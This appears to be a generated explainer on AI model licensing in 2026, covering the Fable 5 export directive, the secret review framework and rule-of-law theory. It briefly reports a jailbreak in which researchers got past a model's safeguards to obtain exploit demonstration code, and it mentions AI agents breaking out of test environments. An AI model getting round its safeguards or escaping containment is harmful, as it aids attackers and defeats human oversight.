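# Rule of law and official discretion in the licensing of AI models

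## What licensing an AI model means, and what the US government did in 2026

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Drug companies need such permission before they sell a new medicine, and arms makers need it before they ship a missile abroad. A licensing regime for artificial intelligence would require a developer to get official permission before releasing a new model. No US federal statute requires this. In 2026, however, the federal government imposed a licence requirement that led one company to switch off two models, asked another company to hold back a third, and wrote a framework for testing models but kept the framework's contents secret. Lawyers, companies and officials disagree about whether this amounts to licensing without a licensing law. They also disagree about whether officials with the power to stop a release should follow rules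 fixed and published in advance or use their own judgement in each case.

### Frontier models and licences

The models in question are large AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training produces a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most users of the leading commercial models never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's machines and get replies, and businesses build the same exchange into their products through an application programming interface, or API. A developer can therefore cut off every user of such a model within hours. Remote access also matters for export law, because it is far from obvious that a customer in Toronto who reads a reply has received the model itself.

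A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, calls the term a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A model that counts as frontier in April may be ordinary by December, so a rule about frontier models needs either a measure that somebody keeps up to date or an official who decides which models qualify. The Center considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

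Licensing is a heavy way to control a risky product. The maker must wait for permission, so an authority that never answers has in effect refused. A government can instead let the maker sell unless somebody stops it, either by requiring only that the maker notify it first or by letting anyone sell and making them pay for harm afterwards. De facto licensing is official control over releases that works like licensing although no law requires permission. A government can achieve it if companies come to believe that releasing a model without official approval will leave them worse off than waiting for it.

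### Statutes, executive orders and export control

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It can require private companies to do things, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies under him. It can direct how officials use their existing powers, but it cannot create new powers over private companies, which have to come from a statute or the Constitution. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

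Congress has given the executive a real licensing power over exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations.

"Export" in these rules covers more than shipping. It includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Most people who are not citizens or lawful permanent residents count as foreign persons. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a colleague from India who is in the country on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. BIS usually works from published lists of controlled items, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which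 tells it in confidence that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains deemed exports and "is informed" letters, both of which mattered in June 2026.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

The government's concern dates from April 2026, when Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The Center for American Progress traces the whole sequence that followed to this announcement. A bank can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but a thief can use it to find them first. One natural compromise is to give defenders a head start, and nearly everything the government did afterwards involved early access for a chosen group of "trusted partners". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*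 (2026) reports that the company's staff worked closely for ten weeks with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies while officials developed their approach.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which covers models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

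The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Since the process is classified, a developer learns of an assessment only if officials choose to share it.

The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can then work with officials to select the trusted partners who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so a developer that followed the whole sequence could wait well over a month before releasing the model to the public.

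Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give a department, so Commerce kept its licensing power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue on the basis of the order.

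Trump could not lawfully have gone much further by order alone, according to an analysis at Just Security, an online forum on national security law. He invoked no statute that would support a permit system, and the analysis predicts that courts would quickly have blocked one without such support. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria catch too few models or if the review is too short to find the danger. The Service also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release. Voluntary testing therefore predated the order, which added a classified threshold and gave officials a say in who gets a model first.

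In the same order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Anthropic later promised to take part.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's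 safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their own tools also faced a problem, because a foreign employee might reach the model indirectly through software that passed requests along. The National Law Review called the directive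 the first known American use of export control against a particular frontier model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a provision of the 2018 Act on "interim controls" for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation under which BIS can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The factual ground, which came out in other ways, was a report by Amazon researchers that the government had learned of. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to get the model to identify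 software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. According to Anthropic, older and weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities when its staff tested them, and every model they tried could produce the same demonstration. No developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, Anthropic wrote, the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. These are a company's findings about its own product and should be discounted accordingly, but the letter contained no technical case, so there was little evidence to weigh against them. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign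 intelligence services, but it could find no precedent for turning a fear about certain countries into a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

The legal theory was also new, because Commerce had to treat a reply from a model as a release of the model. In three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user never receives the technology or the source code. A Fable customer receives neither. Commerce's best argument is probably that access over time leaks some of what makes the model valuable, since someone who asks it enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay doubts that this argument is enough. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat handing over the finished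 program as a deemed export. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

Members of Congress had begun asking questions by then. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, described the action as a significant new application of the department's authority. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The year's most forceful act against an AI model was therefore the decision of one department, made ten days after the president had ordered half a dozen offices to build a joint process.

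Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The letter exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not change the requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June another letter ended the requirement for both models. Published counts of the shutdown's length differ by a day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) gives 18 days, which is the time from the directive of 12 June to the letter of 30 June. Counts of 19 days run to 1 July, when Anthropic restored access.

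The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier and made several promises, not because anyone had found the bypass harmless. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more innocent requests from programmers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic would look for security risks on its own initiative and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government when it saw malicious use. Anthropic also lists earlier access for government testers, a share of its computing power for government research, and dedicated staff for joint work, though it presents part of this as a continuation of what it already did. These terms may have been sensible, but no published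 test required them, and other developers could not tell from them what they would have to do to keep their own models on sale.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the first relaxation, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the model as a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media, because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI describing the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the news site Axios reported that the administration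 had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's notice of the preview, Altman's post and the Axios report.

As far as anyone has reported, no export directive backed the request. OpenAI could have launched as planned without breaking any law that officials had invoked. It waited instead, and the public learned that it could go ahead when an official approved.

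The framework was supposed to replace such improvisation. Three days before the 1 August deadline, outsiders still did not know how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, or whether the scheme was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The administration met the deadline. But according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it.

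Secrecy affected some developers more than others. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the companies that had read the rules were large and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. (Open-source developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, so they cannot recall one as Anthropic recalled Fable.) A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had filed a freedom of information request and then sued. The government responded with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) saw them and judged, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that they revealed the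 framework only "very partly".

### Voluntary scheme or de facto licensing

The administration presents all this as cooperation. In the order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and set a policy of working collaboratively with the private sector. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the same aims of innovation, cyber defence and American leadership. Calling this cooperation is hard to fault as a statement of law, because no developer has a legal duty to submit a model under the framework. The Fable directive was issued under the export rules instead, and the department withdrew it in under three weeks.

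The Center for American Progress, one of the critics, argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Officials decide which models need attention, using a standard that outsiders cannot read, and help choose who gets early access. A developer considering declining knows that Commerce took a rival's flagship product off the market with a letter on a Friday afternoon. Two weeks after that letter, OpenAI did as officials asked. The Center considers a programme under such conditions voluntary in name only.

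The label covers two different events. For 18 days Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement, backed by a threat of prosecution, and the doubt is whether export law could support it. OpenAI received only a request. The Center infers from the timing that OpenAI complied for fear of the same treatment, but cites no threat against it. The Center may well be right, since a company with a great deal of money at stake does not need an explicit threat to feel pressure. But OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to shape the process that would govern its later models, and the public record does not settle which mattered more.

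The Center's deeper complaint is that secrecy could hide unfair decisions. In its hypothetical examples, officials name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or clear one company's model while holding back that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Outsiders might never find out. The Center thinks the risk is real partly because the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over a separate designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". It objects to the form of the power and the absence of limits on it, but the same article concedes that the action against the Mythos models may have been legitimate, that another administration might have done the same, and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily.

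### The position in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies in it may share models with foreign governments. As of early December, no later report of its publication is known.

Two newer arrangements have joined it. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical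 threats, to keep an internal team that checks those controls, and to submit to outside audit. Trump called the approach self-policing. On 3 December officials and the signatories met and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards and a compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

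On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The Force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the count runs from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. In November the Force's members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* connects this topic with a series of cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Some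 Democrats have dismissed the Force as no substitute for safeguards that Congress has authorized.

Both arrangements may make the companies more careful, but neither, as reported, changes the power that Commerce used in June. The Accord covers how companies monitor themselves, and the Force coordinates and recommends. An official who wanted to stop a model could still use the same export rules, apply the same unpublished threshold and choose the conditions for lifting the order. Congress has not acted either, although Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members are already reworking a bill on frontier models.

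Few of the parties reject the power outright. In the statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most people would want somebody to be able to quickly stop a model that really could help an attacker bring down a hospital or a power grid. But a developer also needs to know beforehand what will get a model stopped, and needs a remedy if officials make a mistake or abuse the power. The question is what would make such a power lawful, predictable and correctable.

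## The rule of law and discretion defined

The rule of law requires governments to exercise power under public, general rules laid down in advance, and people to be able to challenge what officials do. Officials can fall short of it while staying within their legal powers, if the law defines those powers loosely enough. Critics who say that the Fable directive violated the rule of law therefore do not necessarily mean that it was illegal. Much of the modern argument goes back to Dicey, Hayek, Fuller and Raz, who disagreed about how much the idea covers.

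### Four accounts of the rule of law

The classic English account of the rule of law is Dicey's textbook *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, first published in 1885. Dicey, an Oxford law professor, used the phrase in three senses. First, the government may punish people or take their goods only for a distinct breach of law, established in the ordinary courts. Second, officials answer to the same law and courts as everybody else, so a minister who exceeds his authority may have to pay damages like any private citizen. Third, the liberties of English people grew out of court decisions in particular disputes, whereas in many other countries they began with a declaration of rights.

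Dicey emphasized court decisions because he thought a right was worth little without a remedy. France's constitution of 1791 proclaimed freedom of conscience and of the press, but neither was safe at the height of the Revolution. The English Habeas Corpus Acts proclaimed no rights, but they gave prisoners a way to get before a judge, and Dicey thought them worth "a hundred constitutional articles" on liberty. By this measure, a developer is badly placed under the executive order of June 2026, because Trump included a provision that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

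Dicey distrusted discretion altogether, because "wherever there is discretion there is room for arbitrariness". The standard objection, made in the Allahabad High Court's *Rule of Law*, is that he confused discretionary power with arbitrary power. Arbitrary power is unaccountable, whereas the law both grants and limits the wide discretion of modern officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, some people still hold that discretion is incompatible with the rule of law, while others think compatibility depends on how the law frames and authorizes the discretion. It is hard to see how a licensing office could function on the stricter view, since somebody has to judge whether a test result shows a real danger.

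The economist Hayek (1944) emphasised foresight in *The Road to Serfdom*. He wrote that under the rule of law a government is "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can predict with fair certainty how it will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. He compared such rules to the Highway Code, which governs how drivers behave on the road but not where they go. He could accept building regulations and factory laws, even unwise ones, provided that legislators meant them to be permanent and nobody used them to favour or harm particular people.

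Hayek also distinguished the rule of law from legal authority. A legislature can pass a law that lets a board do as it pleases. Everything the board does is then legal, but no rule limits it. Congress could, for example, resolve most doubts about the legal basis of the Fable directive with one sentence allowing the Commerce Secretary to block any model he considers dangerous. Developers would know no more than before about which models he would block.

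Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, asked what it takes for a ruler to make law at all. Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king called Rex who sets out to make law for his subjects and bungles it in eight different ways. Turned into requirements, the eight failures that *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists come out like this:

1. There are rules, so that officials do not decide every issue ad hoc.
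2. Officials publish the rules, or at least make them available to the people who must obey them.
3. The rules look forward, and rulers do not abuse retroactive legislation.
4. People can understand the rules.
5. The rules do not contradict each other.
6. The rules do not require conduct beyond people's powers.
7. The rules do not change so often that people cannot steer by them.
8. Officials apply the rules as announced.

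Fuller thought that a total failure on any one of these leaves a country without law, but he treated perfect compliance as a goal that is never quite reached.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, defined the rule of law narrowly. In a 1977 essay he argued that it is only one of the virtues a legal system can have, and that we should not confuse it with democracy, justice or human rights. *Lost Virtue* (2018) recalls his comparison with the sharpness of a knife, a quality that serves good and bad ends alike. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, quotes him calling it "essentially a negative value", one that reduces a danger which law itself creates. Raz also accepted that governments constantly have to give orders to particular people, and asked only that open, clear and stable general rules guide those orders. So whether a letter addressed to a single company violates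 the rule of law depends on how far the rules behind it determined what it could contain.

### What discretion is, and what it is not

Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor at Chicago, wrote the standard American work on official discretion, *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He defined an official as having discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose among courses of action or inaction. A limit that nobody enforces is not effective, and an official who leaves a model alone exercises discretion just as much as one who blocks it. Davis worried about the power not to act, and wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate".

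Davis wanted to abolish discretion where government could do without it, and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining means setting outer bounds, mainly by making rules. A law might, for instance, allow officials to hold back a model only because of what it can do in a cyberattack. Structuring means controlling how the official decides inside those bounds, mainly through openness, as when an agency must state its criteria and give reasons. Checking means that somebody else, such as a superior or a court, supervises the decision and can correct it. Davis wanted "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", rather than as much control as possible.

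In a review, *Culp: Discretionary Justice*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) complained that Davis never explained how to find that optimum. Davis also had no before-and-after evidence that an agency became fairer once it followed his advice. He greatly admired the federal tax regulations, which then filled more than four thousand double-column pages. Reiss answered that an official with more rules has more to choose from, so adding detail can increase discretion. Reiss guessed that, of the three remedies, openness protects people best but may also be the easiest to subvert. For example, a courtroom is open to the public, but the judge and the lawyers can settle matters in the judge's chambers. These criticisms are fair, and the one about detail should concern anyone who drafts rules for AI models, because they will be tempted to add more rules for each new kind of test and safeguard.

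Officials with discretion can differ widely in how free they are. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) illustrates this with a sergeant. If a lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has discretion only in a weak sense, because he must use judgement to apply a standard someone else set. He has discretion in a second weak sense if nobody can reverse his choice, even though a standard binds him. If the order is to take any five men, he has discretion in a strong sense, because no standard from above controls his choice. He still deserves criticism if he chooses badly, for instance by picking men out of spite, even though he disobeyed no order.

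Executive Order 14409 left the director of the NSA to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. As far as outsiders can tell, this is close to strong discretion. An official who then compares a particular model with the threshold has only weak discretion. The Commerce Department's discretion in June was also formally weak, because the export rule it could rely on sets a standard, an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. But "unacceptable" is so loose that in practice weak discretion under this standard comes close to strong discretion.

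Discretion is also easily confused with arbitrariness, secrecy and error, which often accompany it. Suppose an official may lawfully test a model for either ten or twenty days. He uses his discretion properly if he picks twenty because the model is unusually complicated, but he acts arbitrarily if he picks twenty because the developer's chief executive insulted the president. Secrecy can exist without discretion. An agency might have to block every model that scores above 80 on a hacking test while keeping that number classified, in which case its officials have no discretion, but developers don't know what score will get a model blocked. Error can occur without discretion or secrecy. Even if the threshold is public, the agency will block the wrong model if a technician records a score of 78 as 87. Publishing the threshold doesn't help that developer, who needs the test run again.

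### The case against unbounded power that officials use well

Some critics object to an unbounded licensing power even if they cannot point to a single bad decision. Their argument can be built from Dicey, Hayek and Davis, and goes roughly as follows.

1. If no known limits bind an official who can block a model, developers and their customers cannot foresee what he will do, and so cannot plan.
2. Nothing makes such an official treat like cases alike, and outsiders cannot tell whether he has.
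3. Developers come to depend on the official's favour, and adjust their behaviour to keep it.
4. Each of these wrongs the people subject to the power, even if every decision is correct.

The conclusion is that an unbounded licensing power is wrong even when each decision is right.

The premise that the rule of law is valuable because it lets people plan is open to doubt. Kogelmann (2026) points to a tension in Hayek, who defended the rule of law on this ground but also defended free markets, which constantly upset people's plans. A start-up that sells an AI tool for lawyers can lose its business because Commerce sends a letter, or because OpenAI adds the same feature to its own product. Development economists usually reply that legal disruptions do more economic harm than market ones. Kogelmann rejects this reply and bases the value of both markets and the rule of law on John Stuart Mill's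 view that a good life consists in exercising creativity. This account seems to fit the AI case better, because a developer whose rival overtakes it can keep selling and improving its model, whereas a developer without a licence cannot offer its model at all.

If every decision is right, a developer who knows what the officials know should be able to predict it by working out the right answer. In 2026 developers did not know this, because the benchmark was classified and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. The premise that discretion makes decisions unpredictable therefore holds where officials keep the criteria or the evidence to themselves. It is much weaker for an office that has no written criteria but has decided openly and consistently for twenty years, because people can plan around its habits.

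The premise about like cases has a similar problem. An official who always decides rightly is certain to treat like models alike only if each model has one right decision, and discretion exists where several decisions are lawful and reasonable. Suppose two models from different companies are equally risky. An official might reasonably clear or hold back either one. If he clears the first and holds back the second, he can defend each decision separately but not the difference between them. This is what Davis meant about leniency, and it is very hard to detect from outside because nobody normally compares the two files. Reiss objected that agencies always enforce selectively because they lack the staff to pursue everyone, and noted that even the tax service chooses returns to audit by a partly random process. That defence doesn't help much here because there are millions of taxpayers but perhaps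 half a dozen American companies building frontier models, so a licensing office could look at all of them.

Dependence is the most serious of the three charges. Dicey's example was Voltaire, whom the French government sent to the Bastille in 1717 for a poem he had not written. Some years later a nobleman had his servants beat Voltaire, who was sent back to the Bastille when he complained. According to Dicey, only Voltaire's fame, resourcefulness and eventual wealth saved him from worse. A writer without these would have had to be much more careful not to offend people. Hayek had a similar worry about economic life, and used the word "privilege" for cases where the authorities reserve the right to make or sell something for people they have chosen. The philosopher Philip Pettit has since named the general condition "domination". In his view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because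 the master can stop being kind whenever he likes.

A company that needs an official's approval for next year's model has a reason not to sue him over this year's. It may also tone down its public criticism or offer help that no law requires, even if the official never asks. When Commerce lifted the Fable controls, Anthropic was promising the government a share of its computing power for research. Anthropic may have been glad to do so, but under such conditions outsiders cannot tell whether a company is helping willingly or in exchange for approval. This also hurts honest officials, who cannot show that the help did not influence their decision.

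The big laboratories, however, have some power to resist. They have lawyers and paying customers, and the government wants their models for its own defence. Anthropic publicly criticized the directive on the day it arrived, while it was already in court with the Pentagon, and had its models back within three weeks. So dependent companies do not always fall silent. The premise that they do holds better for a small developer that cannot afford a month off the market. Published rules would not free either kind of company completely, because somebody still has to apply them, but a developer that has passed a published test can at least say so when an official asks for something more.

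The remaining claim is that an unbounded licensing power is wrong even when the decisions made under it are right. The harm must then lie outside the decisions, in products that nobody starts building and complaints that nobody makes. These losses are real but hard to count. But if Raz was right that the rule of law is one virtue among several, other values can outweigh it, and a government that fears an attack on the power grid next week will say that they do. Defenders of emergency power go further and doubt that anyone can write rules for such a week in advance. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents draw. An unbounded licensing power always does some harm, and a government that wants one owes people a reason for leaving it unbounded. Much of the argument no longer applies once the power is confined, structured and checked as Davis proposed.

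### Four tests of the Fable 5 directive

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, judged the directive on publicity, prospectivity, legality and generality, and concluded that it fell short on all four. Cato's case is good but weaker on some criteria, where the government has a better answer than Cato acknowledges.

**Publicity** means that the people affected know the rules that govern their conduct. Cato's main complaint is that the public learned of the directive from Anthropic rather than from the government, though according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a US official also confirmed it. That complaint is about how the government announces its decisions, and Cato concedes that governments often have to delay such announcements. Anthropic, which had to obey, did get the letter, and the regulations that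 allow such letters are public. The directive fell short on publicity because no published rule told developers what kind of jailbreak makes a model too dangerous for foreign users.

Officials may also have held evidence that they could not disclose. Perhaps an intelligence agency had learned that a foreign service was already using the bypass, or a full explanation would have taught attackers how to repeat it. In either case, a responsible official would have written a short, uninformative letter. Outsiders cannot rule this out. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the kind of information Amazon's researchers obtained is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, but she could judge only from public information. Secret evidence would only partly excuse the letter, however. Anthropic's staff had been working with the national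 security agencies for ten weeks, so officials could probably have shown someone at the company what worried them. A government can also publish the test that a model must pass without publishing the evidence that a particular model failed it.

**Prospectivity** means that people can adjust their conduct to the rules before officials hold them to account. The government can answer that the letter applied only to access from then on and imposed no penalty for the original release. Fuller's ban on abusing retroactive laws permits that, so the directive meets the narrow standard. Cato uses a broader standard, closer to Hayek's, which the directive fails. A few scholars had warned that export law might one day reach AI models, but the laboratories were not planning for it, and the letter took effect at once. The broader standard matters more to a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars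 on training.

**Legality** means that officials act only where they have clear authority. Cato relies on Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who wrote in Just Security that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit badly with systems that answer anonymous users worldwide. The best reply is that Congress deliberately let Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies, presumably because it could not list them in advance. A new use of an old power is not unlawful merely because nobody has tried it. Lawyers can reasonably disagree on this question. Cato's point that the administration had not explained its theory is stronger, since an official who relies on an untested reading of a statute ought at least to say what that reading is.

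**Generality** means treating like cases alike. Other laboratories also sell models with advanced cyber capabilities, so Cato reasons that, if the directive was justified, they should have received letters too. One reply is that the report that prompted the letter concerned Fable 5, and a fire inspector who learns of a blocked exit in one restaurant may close it that evening without first inspecting every restaurant in town. That reply works only if other models might not have the same problem, and Anthropic claimed that rival models, even weaker ones, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is true, officials needed to name some other difference, and they named none in public. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This can be read as an effort to treat a competitor with similar caution, or as further proof of inconsistency, since OpenAI got a request and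 not a legal order.

Cato's four tests omit one of Fuller's requirements, that laws must not demand what people cannot do. This requirement fits the case rather well, because Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time and so could obey only by cutting off everyone. Officials either knew this, and so in effect ordered a complete shutdown under a rule about foreigners, or could have found out by asking.

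### Oppression under general rules

Suppose Congress required anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power to pay a billion dollars for permission to release it. The law would satisfy all four of Cato's tests, because it would be public, apply only to future models, rest on clear authority and treat every developer the same. With careful drafting it would satisfy Fuller's eight as well, but it would still keep everyone except a few giant companies out of the business.

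Dicey recognized that a country under the rule of law could still have harsh laws. He noted that the crowd that stormed the Bastille in 1789 found fewer than ten prisoners, while hundreds of debtors were sitting in English gaols. He still thought the English were right to cheer the fall of the Bastille, because it stood for lawless power and the debtors' prison did not. Voltaire, too, had admired England as a country where the laws might be harsh but nobody lived at the mercy of someone's whim. Hayek went further and said that it often matters more that a rule applies to everyone than what the rule is. That is true of which side of the road to drive on, but much less true of who may publish a piece of software.

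Raz originally admitted all of this and said that a good legal system needs other virtues too. Late in his career he took a more demanding view. In the passage that *Lost Virtue* quotes, he concluded that the rule of law helps to secure that government acts "with the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed". On this view, the billion-dollar fee would violate the rule of law if legislators had designed it to protect the companies that could pay, but not if they honestly believed that only very rich companies could keep a model safe. Raz still held that honest mistakes about people's interests are ordinary politics. Somebody who suffers from such a mistake has to get the law changed. The English courts were applying the law when they sent debtors to gaol, and most imprisonment for debt ended only when Parliament passed a new statute in 1869.

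## Published criteria: how precise and how public

How precise the criteria should be and whether they should be public are separate questions, although critics of the 2026 framework often treat them as one. If Congress banned the release of any "dangerous" AI model, everyone could read the law, but a developer with a finished model could not tell whether it applied. A classified cutoff score on a specific test would be precise but equally useless to the developer. A government must also decide both whether to review a model and whether to hold it back, and a test that suits the first decision may not suit the second.

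### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

Lawyers usually discuss how precise a law is in terms of rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the best-known economic analysis, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers who write a rule settle the content of the law before people act, whereas those who write a standard leave a judge or official to settle it afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) uses water pollution as an example. Lawmakers can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or they can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and let the courts decide later which ones qualify.

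In either case, somebody has to find out what is hazardous. If the government writes the list, it pays for that research once, at the start. If it writes the standard, it saves that money, but each factory has to guess what a court will decide, and each court has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Kaplow concludes that rules are better for things that happen often, such as dry cleaners disposing of their solvents. If one factory uses a chemical once in ten years, a rule about it is probably not worth writing.

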